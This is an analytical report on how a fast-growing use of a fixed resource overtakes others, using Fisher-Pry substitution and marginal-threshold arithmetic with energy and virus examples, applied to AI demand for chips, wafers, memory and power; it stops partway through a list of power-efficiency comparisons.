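# Sudden shifts in resource shares under exponential growth, and how to test for them in AI computing

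## What a sudden shift in share is

A sudden shift in share happens when one use of a limited resource goes from a negligible part of the total to most of it within a few years, while growing at a constant rate. For example, a customer might buy 1% of a factory's fixed yearly output and double the order every year. The customer's share would rise to 2% the next year, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. After three years, most people at the factory would still think of this customer as a minor account. Before the seventh year is over, the customer would need the entire output, twelve months after needing half of it.

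The customer's order doubles in that last year, as it does every year, but the effect on the factory's other buyers is disastrous. Much of the argument about AI's demand for advanced chips, memory and electricity is about whether those resources are in the early years of this pattern, in the late ones, or not following it at all.

In this report, the pool is the limited resource that several uses draw on, such as a year's output of advanced chips. The entrant is the fast-growing use, and the incumbents are all the other uses, which grow more slowly. The entrant's share is the amount it uses divided by the size of the whole pool, with both measured in the same unit.

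### Constant growth and other kinds of jump

Two other events can look like a sudden shift in share. One is a jump in the growth rate, where a use that grew by 20% a year starts to double every year because of a war, a subsidy or a much better product. The other is a jump in level, where use rises sharply once and then grows at its earlier rate. A single huge government order would cause this, as would moving a category from one column of the statistics to another.

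A chart with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal percentage changes, distinguishes the three cases. A jump in the growth rate appears as a bend in the line, a jump in level appears as a step, and constant growth appears as a straight line, even when the share changes dramatically. From here on, "sudden shift in share" refers only to the straight-line case. It is also the only case whose timing anyone can hope to predict from past growth alone, because a bend or a step needs a cause that may not be present in the earlier data.

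### Three meanings of "threshold"

Someone who claims that a technology has reached an absolute threshold may mean that the entrant's use now equals the pool's spare capacity, its yearly growth, or its total size. The entrant can reach these levels years apart. In the invented example below, the pool starts at 100 units and adds 8 a year. The entrant starts at 1 unit, doubles yearly and always outbids the incumbents, who would otherwise use all the added capacity.

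| Year | Pool | Entrant | Incumbents | Idle | Entrant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 96 | 3 | 1% |
| 1 | 108 | 2 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 116 | 4 | 112 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 124 | 8 | 116 | 0 | 6% |
| 4 | 132 | 16 | 116 | 0 | 12% |
| 5 | 140 | 32 | 108 | 0 | 23% |
| 6 | 148 | 64 | 84 | 0 | 43% |
| 7 | 156 | 128 | 28 | 0 | 82% |

The entrant fills the spare capacity in year 2, when its share is about 3%. Its growth takes no capacity from anyone else until then, but every unit it adds afterwards comes out of growth that the incumbents had counted on.

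By year 3 the entrant uses 8 units, as much as the pool adds in a year. Because its use doubles every year, it needs 8 more units the following year, which takes up the whole expansion and leaves the incumbents' total use unchanged. The marginal threshold is the share at which the entrant's yearly increase equals the pool's. Past it, the incumbents as a group must start to use less. The entrant's increase equals its current use only because it doubles; a use growing by 30% a year would add 30% of its current level. Displacement is a fall in the absolute amount the incumbents use, caused by the entrant. In this example it begins in year 5.

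The entrant's use would equal the whole pool a few months after year 7. The crossover, the date when its share reaches 50%, is a more practical marker. It falls early in the year after year 6.

In this example, the incumbents run into trouble when the entrant uses only about 6% of the total, roughly three years before the crossover. The same share could be harmless if the entrant grew more slowly or the pool grew faster.

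### Fisher and Pry's substitution model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described how a new product replaces an old one that meets the same need, as when margarine replaces butter, detergent replaces soap, or plastic replaces leather. Peterka and Fleck (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, call this perhaps the first systematic attempt to forecast technological change with a mathematical model.

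The model's central assumption is that the new product's share grows at a percentage rate proportional to the share the old product still holds. At the start the old product holds nearly the whole market, so growth is close to exponential, a feature that *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) also derives. When the new product has half the market, its share grows at half the original percentage rate. Near the end the old product has almost no share left to lose, and the curve flattens, giving it an S shape.

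The factory example has no such flattening, because the customer's order doubles until it reaches a limit. In Fisher and Pry's model, the ratio of new to old grows at a constant rate. If that ratio starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every year, the new product reaches half the market after about six and a half years, then takes as long again to reach 99%. In the early years, the new product's share and the customer's share follow nearly identical paths.

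Fisher and Pry measured the speed of each substitution by its takeover time, the number of years the new product took to go from a 10% share to 90%. Takeover times in their 17 cases ranged from about eight years, for detergents in Japan, to 58 years, for synthetic rubber and synthetic fibres. Rubber also deviated most from the curve, which Peterka and Fleck attributed to the push for synthetic rubber in the Second World War. That push caused a jump in the growth rate, which the model doesn't allow for.

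Peterka and Fleck point out that shares followed much smoother paths than total production did. A plausible reason is that a boom or recession affects the old and new products alike, so its effect cancels out in the ratio. Fisher and Pry, quoted in Coccia's *Killer Technologies* (2019), call the speed of a takeover a measure of the imbalance between the competitors, so even a superb new product will take over slowly if the old one is also improving quickly.

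Peterka and Fleck offer different explanations for why that imbalance should stay constant for decades, and their introduction admits a weakness in both. Peterka argues that an industry has to earn money to expand, so a steady gap in growth requires a steady gap in profitability, but it is not obvious why the profitability gap would stay steady. Fleck treats adoption as a kind of social learning, but nobody can measure the critical parameters until the substitution is already under way, which is the bigger problem for a forecaster.

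Another family of models gives the same S-curve for a different reason. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the descendants of the 1969 Bass model, which tracks the fraction of a population that has adopted a product, some people on their own initiative and others by imitation. Growth slows in these models because fewer and fewer people are left to adopt the product. That suits refrigerators better than wafers or electricity, where a single buyer can always want more and growth is limited by the size of the pool.

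### Redshift

In 2007 Greg Papadopoulos, then chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, applied similar reasoning to computing as a whole and named the result Redshift. In *Redshift*, Papadopoulos, Schwartz and Woods start from Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. By their account, this halves the cost of a given computation about every 18 months. Demand for traditional business computing, such as payroll and ledgers, grows much more slowly, roughly in line with the company and, across all companies, with world GDP. If the work grows by 5% a year and machines at the same price become 59% more powerful, a company needs about a third fewer machines each year.

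Demand from other uses was growing faster than Moore's law. In Rough Type's *The future of computing demand*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr lists the three that Papadopoulos named in a talk to analysts: video and other rich media on the internet, high-performance supercomputing, and business software delivered as an online service. These would need more machines every year, even as the machines improved. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected this style of computing to dominate the market soon, and the industry's growth to come from outside its traditional segments. In a blog post that Time quoted in 2007, Papadopoulos also predicted "more or less, five hyperscale" computing giants, alongside a few dozen national and regional firms. He was less sure whether the giants would buy sophisticated systems from companies like Sun or build their own, which would reduce the old computer business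 to a market for parts.

Computable, a Dutch-language trade site, later called the forecast number of giants surprisingly close and, if anything, too cautious, because the world needed only three such computers. Sun was not among the winners, and Oracle bought it.

CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* reports figures from the market researcher Synergy, in which the share of all data centre capacity held in companies' own on-premise data centres fell from 56% in 2018 to 32% at the end of 2025, with a forecast of 19% for 2031. Hyperscale operators, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, held 48% of world capacity by April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026).

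Papadopoulos was right about the direction, but "soon" was optimistic, at least in this unit. Eleven years after his talk, on-premise sites still held more than half of capacity. The later change wasn't very sudden either. The ratio of all other capacity to on-premise capacity rose from about 0.8 to 2.1 in about seven years, or roughly 15% a year, far short of doubling each year.

His claim about where growth would come from was more accurate. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* describes a sustained period of essentially no growth in on-premise capacity, so nearly all new capacity in that period was added elsewhere.

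John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CRN that on-premise capacity had stayed more or less constant and was now rising as companies install their own AI servers. If it was flat from 2018 to 2025, total capacity must have grown by about three quarters. The incumbents then lost 24 percentage points of share without losing capacity, which is a large shift in share with no displacement, in the terms above. Broadband Breakfast makes the easy mistake of describing the change as a decline in enterprise-owned infrastructure.

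There is also reason to doubt that different growth rates explain the whole shift. The Synergy figures group data centres by who runs them, while Redshift grouped computing by what people use it for. When a company moves its payroll to Amazon's machines, a slow-growing use is therefore counted as hyperscale. In *The Network is the Computer*, a conversation with Graham-Cumming (2019), Papadopoulos himself attributed the concentration of computing to management, control and capital cycles.

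### How an AI chip is made

Data centre capacity is a broad pool of resources. AI computing also draws on several narrower pools, which correspond to the stages of making an AI chip and to the chip's parts. Each of these pools has its own suppliers and incumbents.

Chip makers work on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. They form many copies of a circuit on each wafer, then cut the wafer into separate pieces called dies. One wafer holds several hundred phone processors but only about sixty of the largest AI processors, so the industry usually states its capacity in wafers rather than chips.

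A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. N3 is the 3-nanometre family of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The number no longer refers to the size of any particular part. A production line for one node cannot quickly switch to another, so each node is nearly a separate pool of manufacturing capacity.

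DRAM is the ordinary working memory of phones, personal computers and servers. It holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most DRAM, on different production lines from those that make processors.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM built by stacking eight or more memory dies and connecting them with vertical wiring, which lets data reach the processor much faster. Its main use is in AI chips. Because HBM is made from DRAM wafers, it competes with ordinary memory for factory space.

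Advanced packaging joins these parts into one AI chip. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base layer that connects them with very fine wiring. Each chip needs processor dies, HBM stacks and packaging capacity, so whichever is scarcest limits how many chips can be made.

### The steps of the test

Judging whether a technology has reached the threshold in one of these pools takes five steps.

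1. Choose the resource and the unit. AI could hold a large share of one node's wafers and a tiny share of all wafers at the same moment, and a claim about "chips" could mean either.
2. Estimate how fast the entrant and the incumbents grow, from several years of data where they exist, with a range instead of a single figure.
3. Compute when the entrant passes the marginal threshold and when it reaches the crossover, on the assumption that growth holds.
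4. Check the conditions behind that assumption. The entrant must be able to outbid the incumbents, its own demand must not run out first, and the pool must be slow to expand.
5. Look for signs that incumbents are already giving way, such as higher prices, longer waits and cancelled products. If the computed date for the marginal threshold has passed and none of these has appeared, something in the earlier steps is probably wrong.

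## The arithmetic of crossing a threshold

Calculating when an entrant crosses a threshold requires only a starting share and two growth rates. The calculation depends on whether the resource pool expands to meet all demand or grows at its own pace while the entrant and the incumbents compete for it. An entrant that is harmless in the first case can ruin the incumbents in the second. Calculations below without a cited source are this report's own.

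### When both uses can grow freely

Suppose the entrant's use grows by a constant factor every year, and the incumbents' use grows by a smaller constant factor. The ratio of the entrant's use to the incumbents' then grows each year by the first factor divided by the second, which is called the relative growth. If the entrant's use doubles every year while the incumbents' grows by 10%, relative growth is 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, so the ratio rises by about 82% a year.

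The share follows from the ratio:

share = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

The share equals the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so a ratio of 1 to 99 is a share of 1%, and a ratio of 9 to 1 is a share of 90%. While the ratio is tiny, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the share grows about as fast as the ratio. Later the denominator grows too, which produces the flattening in Fisher and Pry's S-curve.

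Logarithms turn this S-curve into a straight line. The log odds of a share is the natural logarithm (ln) of the share divided by 1 minus the share, which is the same thing as the logarithm of the ratio. Multiplying a number by a constant factor adds a constant amount to its logarithm. Therefore:

log odds in year t = log odds at the start + t × ln(relative growth)

The slope of the line is the difference between the logarithms of the two yearly growth factors. On this scale, a share of 1% is −4.6, 10% is −2.2, 50% is 0, 90% is +2.2 and 99% is +4.6.

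Epidemiologists use the same line to track a new variant of a virus as it replaces older ones. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* shows that when all strains grow exponentially, the log odds of the new variant's frequency rise linearly, with a slope equal to the difference in growth rates. Kaldasch (2013), in *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market*, reaches the same result for competing products. If one product has a constant advantage in "fitness", roughly the rate at which its sales pay for more production, it gains share along Fisher and Pry's substitution curve.

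The straight line makes durations easy to compute:

years needed = ln(later ratio ÷ earlier ratio) ÷ ln(relative growth)

For a share to go from 1% to 50%, its ratio to the rest has to rise from 1/99 to 1, a 99-fold increase that takes 6.6 doublings. Going from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase, from 1/9 to 9, which takes 6.3 doublings. In Fisher and Pry's model, the takeover time is the time a share takes to go from 10% to 90%. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti, Nakicenovic, Peterka and Fleck instead use the time from 1% to 50%, which they call the time constant of the system. They put it at about 100 years for the world's energy sources and about 25 for oil in West Germany.

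The table below converts these durations, and some from the previous section, into relative growth.

| Substitution | Yearly growth of the ratio | From 1% to 50% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy sources | 5% | 100 years | 96 years |
| Synthetic rubber and fibres | 8% | 61 years | 58 years |
| Other data centres against on-premise ones | 15% | 33 years | 31 years |
| Oil in West Germany | 20% | 25 years | 24 years |
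| Detergents in Japan | 73% | 8 years | 8 years |
| A ratio that doubles yearly | 100% | 6.6 years | 6.3 years |

Most of these shifts would not have felt sudden. A shift takes less than a decade only if the ratio grows by more than about 55% a year.

The formula can also be checked on a much shorter timescale with viruses. According to *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Major Genetic Lineages in Moscow*, the Delta variant took 75 days to pass half of new cases in the city's samples, while Omicron, with a logistic growth rate 1.8 times as high, took 38. If both had started from the same share, the formula would give about 42 days for Omicron. The two variants may not have been equally common when first detected, which could explain the small gap.

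You can't tell from a series of shares alone whether the incumbents are shrinking. A similar problem arises in *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity*. Its formula contains the old variant's growth rate and the new variant's proportional advantage, but fitting it to the new variant's share over time gives only their product. Separating them requires outside information about how fast the epidemic was growing.

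Different changes in the absolute amounts of a resource can produce the same shares. From the same starting point, an entrant that doubles while incumbents grow by 10% ends up with the same share as one that grows by about 64% while incumbents shrink by 10%. Incumbents lose resources only in the second case, so testing for displacement requires absolute amounts as well as shares.

The straight line also depends on there being only two competitors. Mercure (2012), in *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes*, shows that exact S-curves of this kind arise with two technologies, or in extreme cases where one technology beats or loses to all the others, and that competition among several generally follows other paths. Treating all the incumbents as one competitor is therefore an approximation. Even if each incumbent grows at a constant rate, the faster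 ones gradually make up more of the group, which slowly raises the group's growth rate and lowers the entrant's growth relative to it.

### When the pool grows at its own pace

Free growth requires a pool that can expand as fast as its users want, and many pools can't, at least for some years. In the second version of the calculation, the pool grows at its own fixed rate and the incumbents get whatever the entrant doesn't use.

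An identity in Mercure's paper covers both versions. Over a short interval, the growth rate of a technology's share equals the growth rate of the technology minus the growth rate of the whole. When everyone can grow freely, a large entrant pulls up the growth of the whole, the gap between the two rates closes, and the share levels off. When the pool's growth is fixed, the gap stays open and the share grows exponentially until there is nothing left to take:

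share in year t = starting share × (entrant's growth factor ÷ pool's growth factor)^t

The rest of this section uses the example of a pool of 1,000 units that grows by 10% a year. The entrant starts with 1 unit, a share of 0.1%, and doubles its holding every year.

| Year | Pool | Entrant | Incumbents | Entrant's share | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 4 | 1,206 | 0.3% | −5.7 |
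| 4 | 1,464 | 16 | 1,448 | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| 6 | 1,772 | 64 | 1,708 | 3.6% | −3.3 |
| 7 | 1,949 | 128 | 1,821 | 6.6% | −2.7 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 256 | 1,888 | 12% | −2.0 |
| 9 | 2,358 | 512 | 1,846 | 22% | −1.3 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 1,024 | 1,570 | 39% | −0.4 |
| 11 | 2,853 | 2,048 | 805 | 72% | +0.9 |
| 12 | 3,138 | 4,096 | none left | impossible | |

The share grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, each year. The number of years needed to reach a threshold is the logarithm of the required growth factor divided by the logarithm of 1.82. The entrant passes 1% after about 3.9 years, 10% after 7.7 and 50% after 10.4. It would need the whole pool after about 11.5 years.

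If the pool can expand freely, the incumbents grow by 10% a year whatever the entrant does. After the same eleven and a half years, the entrant has caught up with them and holds a 50% share. The pool is then twice as large as in the table, and the incumbents have never lost a unit. The entrant grows identically in both cases, so the outcome for the incumbents depends only on whether anyone can supply the extra units.

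### The marginal threshold

At the marginal threshold, the entrant and the pool grow by the same amount in a year. The entrant's increase is its current use times its growth rate, and the pool's increase is its size times its growth rate. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by the pool's size gives:

marginal threshold = pool's yearly percentage growth ÷ entrant's yearly percentage growth

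In the example, the threshold is 10% ÷ 100%, or a share of 10%. It would be as high as 50% only if the pool grew half as fast as the entrant. The entrant can gain share quickly only if the pool grows much more slowly than that, and in that case the incumbents stop growing while they still hold nearly all of the pool.

The timing of the crossing depends slightly on whether growth is measured over a year or at an instant. When the entrant holds a 10% share, its increase over the next twelve months equals the pool's, so the incumbents use the same amount at the end of that year as at the start. Their use rises a little during the year, peaks about halfway through, when the entrant holds nearly 14%, and then falls back. An analyst who compares the increases over the past twelve months will see them match only at the end of that year, when the entrant's share is already 18%. These three shares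 are much closer together when growth is slower.

*Peaking* (2022), a report by Kingsmill Bond and Sam Butler-Sloss of the energy think tank RMI, republished by CleanTechnica, applies the same rule to fossil fuels. If energy demand grows by 1% a year and renewables by 20%, renewables supply all the growth once their share reaches 5%. If the rates are 3% and 30%, they do so at 10%. If fossil fuels and renewables are the only two sources, fossil fuels still hold 90% to 95% of the market when demand for them peaks. Bond and Butler-Sloss argue that this is why the peak so often takes incumbents by surprise.

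One of their examples gets the rule wrong, and the mistake is easy to repeat. It compares the market's yearly growth with the level of electric car sales instead of the yearly increase in those sales. They say that car demand used to grow by about 3 million new cars a year, and that electric car sales took only five years, from 2015 to 2020, to reach 3 million. Sales that go from half a million to 3 million in five years grow by about 43% a year. At that rate, they have to reach about 7 million before they add 3 million in a year, which takes more than two further years.

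The entrant's share at the start of a year, divided by the marginal threshold, is the fraction of the pool's growth that the entrant takes during the year. In the main example, an entrant with a 5% share is halfway to the threshold and takes half of the growth.

In 2025, for example, Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that world solar generation rose by 636 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) to 2,778 TWh, an increase of 30%. Total electricity demand rose by 849 TWh to 31,779 TWh, according to Argus Media's summary of the same review. Solar's share in 2024 was therefore about 6.9%. Demand grew by about 2.7%, which puts solar's marginal threshold at about 9.2%. Dividing 6.9 by 9.2 gives 75%, the share of demand growth that Ember credits to solar. The two figures must match, apart from rounding, because the rule is an accounting identity, so the match confirms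 the arithmetic but is not evidence about what happens next.

Wind and solar together were almost exactly at their threshold in 2025. They grew by 18% that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, so their threshold was about 15%. Ember calculates that they met 99% of the growth in demand, while fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2%.

Wind and solar did not quite cause that small fall on their own. They grew by roughly 841 TWh, about 8 TWh less than demand did, so all other sources as a group still grew slightly. Fossil generation fell because other low-carbon sources, such as nuclear power, added about 46 TWh. This was also a single year, and Ember mentions strong hydropower output and unusually slow demand growth in India. A technology this close to its threshold can fall back below it in any year when demand jumps.

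Forecasters have also used the threshold to date the peak of fossil fuels as a whole, with less success. In 2018 Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of the energy transition, published a forecast based on just two assumptions, the growth rates of energy demand and of solar and wind. It put the tipping point at the moment when solar and wind supply about 6% of all energy. According to edie, Carbon Tracker assumed that demand would grow by 1% to 1.5% a year and expected the peak between 2020 and 2027, most likely in 2023. With demand growing at that rate, the threshold is 6% only if solar and wind grow by about 17% to 25% a year.

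RMI's *The Renewable Revolution* (2023) went further, claiming that fossil fuel demand had already peaked in 2019. It called the early peak "simple math" and expected demand to plateau until around 2025, then decline permanently. But the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that demand for all major fuels grew in 2025. Renewables and nuclear power met nearly 60% of the growth in energy demand, and fossil fuels met the remaining 40% or so.

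The forecasters' error was in their assumptions, not in the arithmetic, which is simple. If fossil fuels are still growing, either energy demand grew faster than the forecasters assumed, or solar and wind were smaller or grew more slowly. Even a small error in demand growth has a large effect, because demand growth is itself a small number and the threshold is proportional to it. With solar and wind growing by 20% a year, raising demand growth from 1.25% to 2% raises the threshold from about 6% to 10%, and solar and wind need nearly three more years to reach it.

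Solar's progress toward the marginal threshold, where it would account for all of the growth, also depends on which pool one measures. In 2025, according to the IEA, solar accounted for 75% of the growth in electricity but only a little over 25% of the growth in total energy supply.

### How fast incumbents fall after the peak

Incumbents lose little at the marginal threshold itself. In the main example, their use falls by about 2% between year 8 and year 9, which could be attributed to a bad year. It then falls by 15% the following year and 49% the year after.

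CleanTechnica's report calls the flat stretch near the top a plateau and suggests, without claiming a strict method, that it ends when demand is 5% below its peak. By that definition, the plateau lasts about one year in the main example. It lasts about three years if the pool grows by 3% and the entrant by 30%, and about six years if they grow by 1% and 20%. The threshold is lower in the last case than in the second, 5% rather than 10%, but incumbents have much longer to respond.

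How steep the fall can be also depends on whether the pool is a flow or a stock. Yearly car sales are a flow, and the cars on the road are a stock, which Bond and Butler-Sloss say turns over about every 15 years. If nobody bought another petrol car or scrapped one early, the petrol fleet would shrink by only about 7% of its original size each year. A fall of 49% in one year, as in the table, is possible in a flow such as a factory's yearly output, because this year's output need not go to last year's customers. In a stock, it would require mass scrapping, which Mercure's model excludes by assumption.

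### Why the shift looks abrupt

In the main example, each tenfold increase in the entrant's share takes just under four years. The first, from 0.1% to 1%, adds 0.9 percentage points. The second, from 1% to 10%, adds 9 points, and the third, from 10% to the whole pool, adds 90. On a chart with a linear scale, the share stays near the bottom for almost eight years and then rises steeply.

A forecaster who extends the recent trend in a straight line misses most of the rise. At year 7 the share is 6.6%, up 3 points from the year before. Adding 3 points a year gives about 18% by year 11, but the true figure is 72%.

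On a log-odds scale, the share follows a straight line with no sudden rise. The log odds increase by 0.6 a year throughout, whether the share is a fraction of 1% or 5%. Bond and Butler-Sloss make a similar point about S-curves, noting that going from 0.2% to 5% can take as long as going from 5% to 50%. The formula for free growth gives similar times for the two stretches, since the ratio doubles 4.7 times in the first and 4.2 times in the second.

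The log odds follow an exactly straight line only when both uses grow freely. In a pool with fixed growth, they climb faster once the entrant is large. They rise by 0.7 between years 8 and 9, and by almost 1.4 between years 10 and 11, because the incumbents are now shrinking. The entrant is still doubling at the same rate, although the bend could be mistaken for a jump in its growth rate. A plot of the logarithm of the entrant's own use rules out such a jump, because that line stays straight.

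### How errors change the dates

Nobody knows the starting share or the growth rates exactly, so the table shows how the main example changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. Times are in years from the start.

| Change | Share reaches 10% | Marginal threshold | Reaches its threshold | Needs the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 10% | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| Entrant starts at 0.2% | 6.5 | 10% | 6.5 | 10.4 |
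| Entrant starts at 0.05% | 8.9 | 10% | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| Entrant grows 60% a year | 12.3 | 17% | 13.7 | 18.4 |
| Entrant grows 150% a year | 5.6 | 7% | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Pool grows 5% a year | 7.1 | 5% | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| Pool grows 20% a year | 9.0 | 20% | 10.4 | 13.5 |

A starting share that is wrong by a factor of two moves every date by only about 1.2 years, because that is how long the entrant's share takes to double. An error in the entrant's growth rate matters far more. If the entrant grows by 60% a year instead of 100%, it reaches 10% after 12.3 years instead of 7.7, and its threshold has moved further away in the meantime.

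An error in the estimated growth rate changes the forecast crossing date less as the entrant gets closer to the threshold. From a share of 5%, the entrant needs 1.2 years to reach 10% if it doubles yearly, and 1.9 years if it grows by 60% a year. The two forecasts are now about eight months apart, compared with 4.6 years at the start, but the incumbents have little time left to use the better forecast. Estimating the rates from early data is therefore the most important practical problem, and it needs separate treatment.

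Starting shares can still be wrong by much more than a factor of two, especially when nobody is counting yet. When the Alpha variant first appeared in the Moscow data, it already had a probability of 16.6% among new sequences. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Major Genetic Lineages in Moscow* attributes this to a lack of samples, which let the variant circulate undetected for some time. In log odds, 16.6% is about two thirds of the way from 1% to 50%.

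Doubling the pool overnight would halve the entrant's share and, in the main example, postpone every later date by about 14 months. If the pool grew 20% a year from the start instead of 10%, exhaustion would come about two years later. To prevent exhaustion, the pool would have to grow as fast as the entrant.

### Growth after the pool runs out

In year 11 of the example, the entrant uses 2,048 units. Doubling again by year 12 would require 4,096, but the pool will have only 3,138. If the entrant took every unit, it could grow by 53% that year. After that it could grow only as fast as the pool, at 10% a year, and its doubling time would rise from one year to more than seven.

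Reserving part of the pool for incumbents hardly changes when the entrant reaches its limit. If incumbents could keep a fifth of the pool at any price, because a government protected them or because they valued the resource enough, the entrant would reach its limit only four or five months earlier. It would still grow 10% a year afterwards.

CleanTechnica's report describes the same end point for renewables, whose growth in the mature stage falls to the low growth rate of total energy demand. In Mercure's model, a technology's growth can be limited sooner by how fast the industry that builds it can expand, even when every buyer prefers it. Rising prices can also slow an entrant well before exhaustion, so real growth will usually slow earlier and more gradually than in the table.

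The entrant's only other way to keep growing is to get more out of each unit. Its useful output is the number of units it uses multiplied by the output per unit. If it holds the whole pool and the pool grows by 10% a year, improving output per unit by 40% a year would raise total output by 54% a year. To keep doubling its output every year, it would have to improve output per unit by 82% a year. Its share used to grow at this same rate, because efficiency gains must now replace all the growth that came from taking share from the incumbents.

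## Choosing the resource, the unit and the total

Gains in output per unit matter for AI long before any pool runs out. The computing power of the AI chips sold each year has recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the silicon, electricity and money behind it have grown by factors of roughly 1.7 to 2. Using 2.5 in the formulas above when the pool is wafers will therefore predict the crossover too early, possibly by years.

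The answer also depends on whether the total is one year's production or everything now in use, and on which other users it includes.

### Yearly sales and the installed stock

Many of the figures on AI computing come from *AI Chip Sales*, a public database kept by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. The database covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025.

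Epoch AI estimated that this computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate's heading refers to a stock, the total capacity available, but the fit used a flow, the computing power sold each quarter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of quarterly sales at 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. The 3.3 figure therefore averages a boom with the slower growth that followed, and 2.5 better describes current growth. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI found the evidence statistically insignificant and noted that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips.

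If sales grow by a constant factor for long enough, the stock grows by the same factor. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows only gradually. In 2025 new computing grew 2.7 times, but Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled. If sales now grow 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow about 2.6 times in 2026 and slightly less in 2027.

A new product's share of sales also moves before its share of the stock. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which replaced the H100 and the similar H200, first appears in Epoch AI's sales estimates in late 2024. Adding up those estimates gives the following shares of all AI computing:

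| Quarter | Blackwell's share of computing sold | Blackwell's share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 27% | 7% |
| Q1 2025 | 48% | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | 54% | 27% |
| Q3 2025 | 58% | 35% |

Blackwell passed half of sales in the second quarter of 2025 but still made up only about a third of the stock in the third quarter. Sales of the H100 and H200 fell by 84% over the year to the third quarter. These older chips were displaced in sales but not in the stock, because every H100 sold still added to the number in existence.

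The share of the stock lagged the share of sales by only about eight months. The lag was unusually short because, when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold.

Whether to measure a flow or a stock depends on the question. Wafer and packaging capacity is a flow, because chip makers use this year's capacity this year or not at all. The stock matters more for questions about who can train and run AI systems now.

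### Computing, power, money and wafers

H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak performance according to its specifications. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform each second by the H100's number. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy, and real performance also depends on things like software and memory speed.

The same chip can count for much more in one unit than in another. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures to compare three chips with an H100. The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the TPU v6e is Google's own chip, and the B300 is a Blackwell chip.

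| Chip | Computing | Rated power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Google's chip looks so cheap partly because the figure is what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. A company that runs on Google's chips can therefore have a large share of computing but a small share of spending. If Nvidia raised its prices, AI's share of spending on chips would rise even if AI used no more wafers.

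Growth rates also differ between units. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured how the leading systems grew from 2019 to 2025, and the sales database allows a similar comparison of the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. The spending figures in the right-hand column come from Epoch AI's price series and are in constant dollars.

| Unit | Leading AI supercomputers, per year | All AI chips sold, 2024 to 2025 |
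|---|---|---|
| Computing | ×2.5 | ×2.8 |
| Power | ×2.0 | ×2.0 |
| Cost | ×1.9 | ×1.7 |
| Number of chips | ×1.6 | ×1.3 |

The units rank in the same order in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) figures and the sales figures, although the two sets cover different machines and periods. The number of chips is the least useful unit, because newer chips contain more silicon. It also depends on what the database includes. Without Amazon's small first-generation chips, which drop out of the data after 2024, the number sold grew 1.5 times.

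None of these sources directly counts the growth in AI's wafer use over the same period, so it has to be converted from growth in computing. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates that computing per unit of chip area improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. Its figures also imply that Nvidia's B200 has about twice the silicon of an H100. Epoch counts a B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the B200 provides only about a quarter more computing per unit of area, and the rest of the gain comes from using more silicon.

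Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Four comparisons give a rate for power:

- The leading supercomputers improved their computing per watt by about 25% a year.
- OpenAI's data centres improved by about 33% a year between 2023 and 2025, on the figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).
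- The chips sold in 2025 were almost 40% better than those sold a year earlier.
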